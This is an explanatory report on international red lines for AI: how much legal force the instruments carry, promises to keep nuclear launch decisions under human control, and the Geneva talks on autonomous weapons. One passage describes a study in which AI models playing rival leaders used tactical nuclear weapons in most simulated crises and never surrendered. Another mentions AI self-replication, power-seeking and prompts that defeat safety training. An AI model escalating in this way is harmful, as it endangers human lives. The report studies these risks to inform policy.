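# International red lines on AI use: what has been agreed, whether it is holding, and where it is decided

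## What an international red line on AI is and how it can bind states

An international red line on AI is a ban that states have adopted, or been urged to adopt, on a particular use or behaviour of AI, regardless of its benefits or safeguards. The best-known proposals would stop AI from deciding on a nuclear launch, weapons from selecting and killing people without human control, and governments from scoring citizens on their social conduct.

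As of early December 2026, several red lines on AI are widely endorsed, but few have legal force. No treaty prohibition written for AI binds the United States, China or Russia. A Geneva conference on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking. Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

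### Bans, thresholds and ordinary rules

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal that the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025, defines red lines as specific prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Much of what people loosely call red lines is not that absolute.

A risk threshold is conditional, because a company may carry on once its safeguards are good enough. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, leading AI companies promised to name the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The organisers of the Global Call nonetheless count company safety frameworks as red lines already in operation, and cite OpenAI's undertaking to halt work on models with critical cyber-attack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. By the organisers' own definition, that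 undertaking is a threshold, because the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards.

Ordinary regulation allows an activity but attaches duties to it, such as testing or disclosure, while a red line prohibits it. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reserves red lines for harms inherent in a system's purpose, for which no safeguard is enough, and leaves to regulation the harms that better design or oversight can reduce. Social scoring is the clearest case for a red line, because making the scores more accurate doesn't change the system's purpose.

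Wording can blur the boundary between an absolute ban and a required safeguard. An army can satisfy a ban on weapons that kill "without meaningful human control" by adding a person to the process, so human control may look like one more safeguard. How strict such a ban is depends almost entirely on what counts as control.

### Lines on use and lines on behaviour

A use line forbids people to use AI for a particular purpose, while a behaviour line forbids building or running AI that acts in a particular way, even when a user asks for it. For impersonation, a use line makes it an offence to clone someone's voice for a fraud, and a behaviour line requires the developer to build a system that never claims to be human. The World Economic Forum (2025) also lists unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems among such behaviours.

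The two kinds of red line need different enforcement. Police and courts can handle a forbidden use much like other forbidden conduct, usually after the event. A behaviour line requires developers to prove before release that a system will not cross it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, acknowledges that developers of large language models probably cannot do this. They cannot fully trace why a model produces a given output, and outsiders keep finding prompts that defeat its safety training.

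Some behaviour lines are also hard to word. A tester can look for a system copying itself without approval, but "power-seeking" is much harder to define. The article suggests defining it as an action that leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving its goals in future, but that might also cover an agent that rents a faster server because its user told it to. States have so far written mainly use lines, while behaviour lines appear mostly in company frameworks and statements by scientists.

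### What older law already forbids

Some uses of AI were already illegal before anyone drafted rules about AI. International humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, with no exception for software. A commander who knowingly releases a weapon that cannot make that distinction breaks the law, whether it is an autonomous drone or an unguided rocket. Similarly, the ban on chemical weapons covers a nerve agent designed with an AI model's help.

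States agree that humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The dispute is over what the law requires of humans. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that it already implicitly requires human control and judgement. The United States regards these as useful guidance for obeying the law, but denies that the law requires them.

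In Austria's view, a weapon outside human control is already unlawful and a treaty would spell out why, whereas in the United States' view, no such rule exists until states write one. Yet Austria sponsors the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, and the United States voted against the December 2025 resolution.

Governments that think existing law is sufficient would rather clarify how it applies, but 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to move towards negotiating a new instrument. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Geneva conference that the instrument should be legally binding and contain "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Relying on general principles has a practical weakness, because an engineer cannot work out from the duty of distinction how long a drone may search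 for targets before a person must look again.

Human rights law sets similar limits outside war. States may restrict rights such as privacy only where the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. In 2019 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, called for a ban on AI systems that fail to comply with human rights norms. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* traces the influence of that call on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. Red lines seem to add to states' existing obligations, although Global Partners Digital argues that they create no new ones. Necessity and proportionality are balancing tests, so if a government argues that it needs a camera network against terrorism, a court has to weigh that argument. A red line against such networks would rule out that defence.

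### The ladder of legal force

States that want an explicit line can choose among instruments of very different strength.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How a party leaves | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company, by its own word | It rewrites its policy | Bad publicity; a lawsuit only if the pledge is also a contract term |
| Joint statement by leaders | The governments of the day, politically | A successor stops repeating it | The other side protests or drops its own restraint |
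| Political declaration | The states that endorse it, politically | A letter, or silence | Criticism from other endorsers |
| General Assembly resolution | Nobody in law; it is a recommendation to all members | A different vote the next year | Debate, perhaps a sharper text |
| Consensus report | Every state in the room, politically | A statement of disagreement, or a refusal to repeat the words | Other states raise it at the next meeting |
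| Regional law | Member states, and firms active there | Amendment, or departure from the union | Fines and court rulings |
| Treaty | The states that join | Formal notice, usually with a waiting period | Legal responsibility to the other parties; sometimes inspections or sanctions |

One sentence, "AI shall not decide on the use of nuclear weapons", shows what these differences amount to.

As a company pledge, the red line would mean that a developer refuses to supply models for launch decisions. Such pledges can cost a company money. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. But a refusal binds only one supplier, and the customer can go to another or build its own system. Companies can also decline to pledge anything. When the European Union offered AI developers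 a voluntary code of practice, Meta refused it, xAI endorsed one chapter, and no Chinese company had signed by January 2026, as Bruun and colleagues report.

On 16 November 2024, the leaders of China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This gave the commitment more weight, because both governments have nuclear weapons. It covers only the decision itself, so an AI warning system that gave a president a false alarm would not breach it. It also has no inspection or complaints procedure. President Biden left office nine weeks after the statement, and no rule obliges a successor to repeat it.

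A political declaration can attract far more states, partly because many of those states have nothing to give up. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those countries boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

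By then the General Assembly had adopted its own version, resolution 80/23. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, though it is only a recommendation. Its scope is also wider, covering the whole apparatus through which a state monitors, orders and launches, rather than just the final decision. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea among those against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state therefore voted for the text, although members had noted in its preamble the Chinese–American affirmation and a similar one by France and Britain.

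France, Britain and the United States voted against the non-binding resolution, objecting that it ignored AI's possible benefits for command systems. Russia also voted against it, and wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, infers that these governments were also guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. This is plausible, because a norm can become customary law if enough states follow it over time out of a sense of legal duty. Customary law binds even states that signed nothing, unless they objected persistently from the start. A state can also object to only part of a text. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia joined the consensus on a 2024 disarmament resolution while declaring that one paragraph of the preamble did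 not bind it.

Every state present accepts a consensus report, including those with the weapons, but any one of them can strike out a sentence. The parties to the CCW, a treaty that restricts particular conventional weapons, used this method to adopt the 2019 principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Such texts are not treaties, but the parties to a treaty may later use them as evidence of how they understood the treaty.

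The nuclear sentence has not been adopted under this procedure. Drafts at the May 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty included language on AI in nuclear command, but it was removed after Russia alone opposed it, according to a commentary in InDepthNews. The conference still failed, mainly over a paragraph on Iran, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) recounts.

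Regional law is the first level at which courts and fines can enforce a red line. The EU's AI Act bans certain practices by governments and companies, but it exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. France, the EU's only nuclear-armed member, could therefore let an AI model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons without breaching the Act.

No treaty contains the sentence. If one did, governments would have to ratify it and write it into their own orders and procedures, and a breach would give the other parties a legal claim. Leaving would take a formal act. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that justify withdrawal. Such requirements make leaving slower and more public but don't prevent it. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a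 newsletter on UN disarmament debates, described states withdrawing from humanitarian disarmament treaties. A treaty also binds only its members. The 75 parties to the nuclear ban treaty have renounced nuclear weapons altogether, so a stronger form of the sentence is already law for them, but the treaty binds no state that has nuclear weapons.

### Five tests for a line

Legal force alone does not reliably predict whether states will respect a red line. An informal understanding that two rivals both want may last longer than a treaty that one of them resents. Five questions give a fuller picture of each line.

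1. **Is there an agreed text?** Campaigners sometimes treat a line as settled when they have only a list of examples. The text also has to be precise enough for an outsider to tell compliance from breach.
2. **Do the states that matter accept it?** Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records broad backing for the Assembly's 2026 draft, but a count of votes gives a small state without drones the same weight as a country that exports them. On nuclear launch, nine governments matter most.
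3. **Do they still accept it?** The United States voted for the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, after a change of administration.
4. **Does practice comply?** The answer can depend on which text one picks. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission, where it helps to analyse large streams of data. That is compatible with the Chinese–American statement about the decision to use the weapons. Whether it meets the Assembly's broader demand for oversight of the entire command system is something outsiders cannot judge from a sentence in a commander's testimony.
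5. **Could anyone detect a breach and answer it?** The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) proposes pairing red lines with incident monitoring, so that regulators have evidence with which to refine and enforce them. This may work for a chatbot that millions of people use. Nuclear command systems are secret by design, and a rival who suspected that software had taken over a launch decision would have almost no way of checking.

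## Keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands

The United States, Britain, France and China, four of the nine nuclear-armed states, have publicly promised that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. Some of their promises cover only the leader's final decision, while others also cover the systems that inform it.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

In July 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. They made the promise in a joint paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because it extends the promise to the warnings and analysis a leader receives before deciding.

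The United States included the same commitment to human control in the first version of its declaration on military AI in February 2023, but left it out of the version that other states endorsed in November. In December 2024, Congress enacted its own policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

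In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a sentence much narrower than the 2022 paper. They committed to human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", leaving out the paper's "informing" and "executing". China had not publicly made such a commitment before.

When the UN General Assembly urged "other similar explicit declarations" in December 2025, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had made none. All five spoke on 30 October 2025, when states explained their upcoming votes on nuclear drafts in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia opposed the draft on AI in nuclear command, while the other four discussed different drafts and did not mention AI.

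Israel is silent because it does not admit to having nuclear weapons and could hardly promise to control their launch. North Korea's position is more worrying because its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law may mean that officers, rather than software, would launch the strike on standing orders, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise that a human will decide at the time.

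### The Assembly's resolution and the reasons for opposing it

Mexico introduced the draft that became resolution 80/23, with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as co-sponsors. Other powers had tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan and Kiribati. Mexico's delegate stressed that the draft set up no new process and had no budget.

The First Committee approved the draft resolution on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi and six nuclear-armed states voted against it, according to Reaching Critical Will. Support rose to 118 votes when the full General Assembly voted on 1 December.

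The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urged "nuclear-weapon States" to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use and explaining how the government puts that into practice. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Russia is the only one without a declaration in the resolution's preamble, so the request applies most strongly to it.

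Russia's delegate called the draft premature. He argued that states had no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", so any commitment would be "speculative in nature" and open to different interpretations. He also objected to considering AI separately from the wider balance between nuclear forces.

Australia voted in favour, though it partly shared the Western nuclear powers' complaint that the text neglected AI's benefits. Its delegate said the draft needed more balance but valued it as a signal that other countries expect human control and openness about nuclear doctrine. The United States also objects more broadly to UN rules on military AI. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States, explaining its vote against a companion resolution, warned of a "global governance regime" with centralised control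 over the technology.

Some opponents of nuclear weapons want a stricter line. According to *Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026), Latin American states are pushing to keep AI out of nuclear command systems altogether. Mexico's resolution is less strict, accepting that such systems may "integrate" AI and asking for human oversight of them. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the parties to the nuclear ban treaty, at their December 2026 conference, called for human control and warned about the risks of building AI into command systems.

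The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. RSIS considers this ongoing forum for discussion the resolution's main achievement.

### The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The treaty's review conference in May 2026 could have produced a text that all five recognised nuclear powers accepted, which the Assembly could not. Because the conference works by consensus, Russia's objection alone removed the language on AI in nuclear command. The chair cut the draft towards the treaty's most basic principles but still could not get it adopted, according to Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The conference broke down mainly over Iran, but settling that dispute would not have restored the language on AI.

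An agreed document would also not have covered four nuclear-armed states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Pakistan's delegate told the First Committee in October 2025 that none of the review conferences' conclusions bound his country.

### From warning to launch

The details of nuclear command and control vary between countries, and many are secret, but the sequence of steps after a suspected missile attack is broadly the same.

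| Step | What happens | What AI could do | Which promises apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Satellites and radars look for missile launches | Pick out a launch from sensor data | The 2022 paper and the resolution |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real, and how large | Estimate its origin, targets and likelihood | The 2022 paper and the resolution |
| Options | Military staff present possible responses | Draft, compare and rank them | The 2022 paper and the resolution |
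| Decision | The leader chooses a response, or waits | Recommend a choice, or in principle make it | All three texts |
| Order | Staff confirm the leader's identity and send a coded message | Route and check the message | The 2022 paper and the resolution; the 2024 sentence only by generous reading |
| Launch | Crews authenticate the order and fire | Assign targets, or fire without a crew | The 2022 paper and the resolution; the 2024 sentence only by generous reading |

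The resolution requires humans to oversee the systems used in the first three steps. Neither the resolution nor the 2022 paper requires a person to check each radar track. Under all three texts, AI may filter the warning and rank the options.

The leader then has very little time to question the system's output. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than half that. Once staff have confirmed the attack and briefed the president, fewer than ten minutes may remain to decide. The president cannot check the satellite data and has to rely on a summary, a confidence level and a short list of responses.

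The case of Stanislav Petrov shows how much can depend on the steps before the decision. In September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. He judged the warning to be false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles, and reported it as a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. Under the wording that Biden and Xi agreed, a government could give Petrov's job to an AI model and still comply, as long as a person made the final decision.

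In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may receive a list of options from an algorithm that leaves out creative solutions a person might have thought of. The list may omit, for example, calling the other leader or waiting for the next radar report. Kimball also fears automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement.

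*Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, accepted at a forum in New York in November 2026 that AI might identify threats more accurately, though he said its speed could shorten the time for deliberation and de-escalation. A system that correctly dismissed a false alarm in 20 seconds would give a leader more time, so the effect depends on how often the software is wrong and whether anyone notices. Developers have no data from nuclear attacks to test it on, so they have to rely on simulations, exercises and past false alarms, which may differ greatly from the crisis in which the system matters.

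An autonomous conventional weapon could lead to nuclear war if it hit a command bunker or a missile base and the country under attack took this for the start of a nuclear strike. Kimball argues that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in this way during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan. The promises about launch decisions would not cover such an attack, because it uses no nuclear weapon and the other side would decide whether to escalate.

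### What experiments show

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London left the decision to use nuclear weapons entirely to AI models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, every model announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from it. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

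At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in those with a deadline. This is troubling because a real decision to use nuclear weapons would also have a deadline.

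This is good evidence against letting a model decide, which no government openly proposes, but weaker evidence about a model that advises. Payne's models were competing against an opponent, with no real lives at stake, which is a very different task from checking a radar report for an analyst. Developers have since replaced all three models with more capable ones, which may behave differently.

The relevant evidence on AI as an adviser comes from experiments on people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

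The participants were ordinary members of the public who faced no risk, so the results may not carry over to generals in a war. Still, missile-warning officers can train with their software for years, while a head of government probably sees it in only a few briefings. If the pattern holds, heads of government may be among the easiest people to mislead, even though all the promises are meant to protect their control.

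### Would a leader ever give the decision away?

There is a strong case that the narrow line around the decision itself will hold. Nuclear weapons are useful to a leader mainly as a threat, and a threat works only if the leader can also choose to hold back. Software that launched by itself would take that choice away, so leaders have little reason to want it. Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches on its own. Biden and Xi gave up no capability they were known to want when they agreed to the 2024 sentence.

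But self-interest can also be a reason to reduce human control. A leader who fears that a surprise attack will kill the whole government may want to guarantee retaliation even then, because its certainty could deter the attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose in the 1980s. The leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a bunker. Designers considered a fully automatic version, but the system that went into service reportedly kept the crew. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

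Britain deals with the same fear without automation. Each prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. So a state can make retaliation likely and leave people in charge of it, though this requires submarines that an enemy cannot find. A country with a small arsenal on land, such as North Korea, has more reason to fear losing all its weapons in a first strike. North Korea has also said the least about human control.

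Critics of the red line mostly accept that leaders want to keep the decision in human hands, but complain that this commitment is too poorly defined to test. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because it has no agreed definitions and no way to hold governments to account. Russia gave a similar objection about definitions as a reason for voting against the resolution, whereas Kimball concludes that the nuclear powers should start discussing them.

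The vagueness would matter in a borderline case. Suppose a system displays a 97% probability of an attack and a single recommended strike, then starts a countdown, and the president presses the button. Every government that has promised human control could claim that this was a human decision, and under the 2024 wording the claim would be hard to dispute. A critic would have a stronger case under the 2022 paper, because "informing" the decision was also supposed to involve people, though one officer glancing at the screen might count as involvement.

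The narrow line therefore seems firm, but it probably rules out little that any of the four governments was going to do. A broader line that protected the quality of the leader's information and the time to consider it would change more, but governments have been much less willing to accept one.

### Making human control something others can check

Several proposals from 2026 are meant to put the broad political principle into practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for agreements that establish operational safeguards. Kimball's list begins with a formal commitment by the major nuclear powers, ideally binding, to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

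He also suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automated barriers inside command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. A firebreak might, for instance, stop a planning tool from passing anything to the network that carries launch orders. This would address the right problem, because it would limit what the software can do instead of relying on a tired officer to catch a dangerous action. But a rival could not easily confirm that the barrier was there, and the owner would worry that an enemy who learned how it worked could use it to block a genuine order.

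Inspectors verified older agreements by counting physical objects. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons until it expired in February 2026, allowed them to visit bases and check the warheads on a missile. Software cannot be verified this way, because a state could show inspectors one version and install another afterward. Showing them the real code would also expose it to the people most interested in attacking it.

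States have reached little agreement on verification methods, even for ordinary warheads. In 2025, Brazil and Norway proposed a UN group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. According to UN Transcripts, Russia told the First Committee that it would not take part and would attach no authority to the group's work. Russia believes verification methods have to follow from a specific treaty. If it applied that view to AI, outside researchers could not develop verification tools before a treaty existed and expect Russia to use them.

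Perry World House is more hopeful. It argues that the speed of AI development is less of an obstacle than people claim, because armies adopt new technology slowly and an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that will still be changing for years. Much military AI also has commercial origins, so some of the standards and testing methods are already public. Two governments could refer to these without revealing a secret programme. For example, they might both promise to test any model used in missile warning against a published standard for false alarms. Neither government could verify the other's results, but each would at least know what the other had promised.

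The easiest measures to check may have little to do with AI. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A country that does not intend to fire before enemy warheads land has less need for a machine that recommends a strike within minutes. Other countries can observe some signs of this policy, such as warheads stored apart from their missiles. The change would protect a leader's time to think, whatever software the warning centre used. But it would be a far larger concession than a statement about human control, and the nuclear powers have mostly been strengthening their deterrents instead.

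### How the line does on the five tests

An agreed text exists to the extent that Biden and Xi used the same words and 118 states voted for a resolution, but none of the texts defines human control. If the facts came out, an outsider could identify a fully automatic launch as a breach, but could not say how much machine advice would count as one.

Acceptance of this red line is widest among states without nuclear weapons. Four of the nine nuclear powers accept some version of it, but none voted for the broader version in the UN General Assembly's resolution. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

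It is harder to judge whether acceptance will last. The United States voted against the resolution in 2025, but so did Britain and France, which both describe human control as long-standing policy, so the vote does not show that the Trump administration has abandoned it. The law Congress passed in 2024 binds American policy more tightly than Biden's statement did, though a later Congress can change it. China's commitment rests only on the 2024 statement, and no war has yet tested either country's promise.

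No government is known to have let AI decide on a nuclear launch. According to Kimball, the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to bring AI into nuclear command to process more information faster. That is compatible with the narrow line, but whether it is compatible with the 2022 paper depends on what officers do with the AI's output, which none of the three governments discloses.

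The red line's greatest weakness is that violations are hard to detect. If a government handed the decision to software, its rivals would probably learn of it only through a defector, a leak or a nuclear launch, and a launch would leave them about half an hour to respond.

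## What a ban on autonomous weapons would forbid, and what armies already do

Autonomous weapons are much older than the campaign against them. US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980. In its automatic mode, it finds incoming missiles by radar and shoots at them without a sailor's order. Few governments or campaigners want to outlaw such weapons. Most of those who want a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

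### Two bans and a set of limits

The best-known version comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has called since 2021 for two bans. One would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would probably cover a drone that kept learning in the field, so that its criteria for identifying targets changed after its last test.

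The other ban would cover weapons that target people. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes barring states from developing or using autonomous weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile, the set of sensor readings that makes them attack, represents a person. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. It would outlaw a drone that targets human body heat, even on a battlefield with no civilians. It would allow a drone that targets tanks, even though they have crews, because its target profile represents the vehicle.

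The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could attack people this way without a serious risk of breaking the law. The law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, and a machine would have to recognise surrender from a gesture or a dropped rifle. The ICRC also expects that such weapons, once developed, could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

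All other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits on their targets, the area and time in which they operate, and the scale of the attack. People would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off. The ICRC would also restrict them to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships, whose status doesn't depend on how they are being used at the time. A civilian bus is a lawful target only while it is carrying troops, and it may be back on its normal route by the time a drone finds it. Phalanx should meet all of these requirements, because it shoots at missiles close to the ship while the crew watches.

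### What the parties to the Geneva convention have accepted

In 2019 the parties to the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. This principle settles only who is responsible for an attack, although campaigners sometimes cite it as if it also settled the argument over human control. An officer who launches a drone that selects a truck as its target by itself, and who accepts responsibility for the result, has complied with the principle.

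The Group of Governmental Experts went slightly further in 2023. It agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation.

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the Group adopted a much fuller text. It contains a definition, prohibitions, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on testing and accountability. The Group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called it a "monumental result", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text is a set of elements for a possible instrument, so it binds nobody. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and should not become the basis of a treaty.

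The prohibitions themselves are modest. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), barred the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also barred attacks on civilians. These bans appear to have survived into the final report, but all of them restate humanitarian law. The provisions that would have added something to existing law fared worse:

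- The ban on targeting people was missing from the December draft, and nobody managed to insert it later.
- The December draft told states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". The ICRC found that this limit had disappeared by July and asked for a stricter version of it, without success in the drafts of the final week.
- A paragraph told states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law. The Chair removed it on 3 September.

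United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the Chair's explanation to the Group for the last deletion. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but he feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had, so he removed the paragraph and left it for future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers. Without the paragraph, the text regulates use far more than production or trade. Unless other law prevented it, a company could build and export a weapon that its own government would be forbidden to fire.

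Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report understated the Group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations. The ICRC had said much the same of the July draft, but insisted that a treaty would need the two missing provisions. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again called for the more ambitious of the two, a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It appeared on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 December 2026, two weeks after the Geneva conference.

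### What each definition would let through

The September text defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. Delegations disputed nearly every part of this definition because none of the rules that follow apply to a weapon outside it.

The longest argument was about the word "lethal". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Varella, 2025) lists China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among those who wanted to keep it. South Korea and Australia later proposed adding "lethal force" to the definition itself, but Panama, Mexico and Ireland objected. Panama's delegate asked whether a weapon would escape the rules if it took off a civilian's leg without killing her, given that humanitarian law protects people from injury as well as death.

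The definition gives both sides something. It mentions loss of life, but an additional paragraph keeps a lethal system within scope when an army uses it to injure someone or wreck an object. The Chair interpreted this on the last day to mean that only a system's capability counts, according to a United Nations transcript. A drone with an explosive charge is therefore covered even when it attacks an empty truck. A machine that could only stun or injure people would not be covered, which matters more for riot police than for armies.

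The emphasis on capability also settled a dispute with India, which wanted the definition to cover only systems "designed to" act autonomously. A manufacturer could then have escaped the definition by describing the autonomous mode as a backup. Ireland called the proposal another loophole, and the Chair noted at the end that the Group had not adopted it.

Another question was whether a weapon must identify its target, as well as select and attack it, to count as autonomous. The US definition mentions only selecting and engaging targets, as does the ICRC's in slightly different words. In January 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson 2026) reported that "identify" was back in the Group's draft. A weapon would have to do all three to meet that definition, so a state could avoid it by splitting the work. For example, one drone could identify ten armoured vehicles and send the list to a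 second drone, which would choose one and attack it. The second drone would fall outside the definition because it had not identified the target.

The Group may have closed this gap almost by accident. The draft had required weapons and technology to be "functionally integrated", but the Chair replaced this with components "operating together", which he said meant the same. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) doubts that. Under the looser phrase, a changing network of sensors, analysis software and launchers could count as one weapon, so the two drones would be covered together. But equipment not usually considered a weapon might also need a legal review merely because it could feed data into an attack. Australia had understood that the text was not meant to cover software that only supplies information.

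Several delegations were more worried about an exclusion for targets chosen by humans than about any of this. A system is outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". Brazil, Ireland, Pakistan and New Zealand considered this a loophole. In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland argued that a human's choice of target means less the longer the weapon operates afterwards. Bangladesh, Panama and the ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose every target in the group.

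The Chair kept his wording but recorded how to read it. On his reading, the definition excludes a weapon sent against a particular formation that an officer has identified, because that formation is a specific group. It does cover a weapon that finds tanks on its own, because "tanks" is a category. His reading is helpful, but it is a statement in the record and not part of the definition.

### Human control as a duty or as good practice

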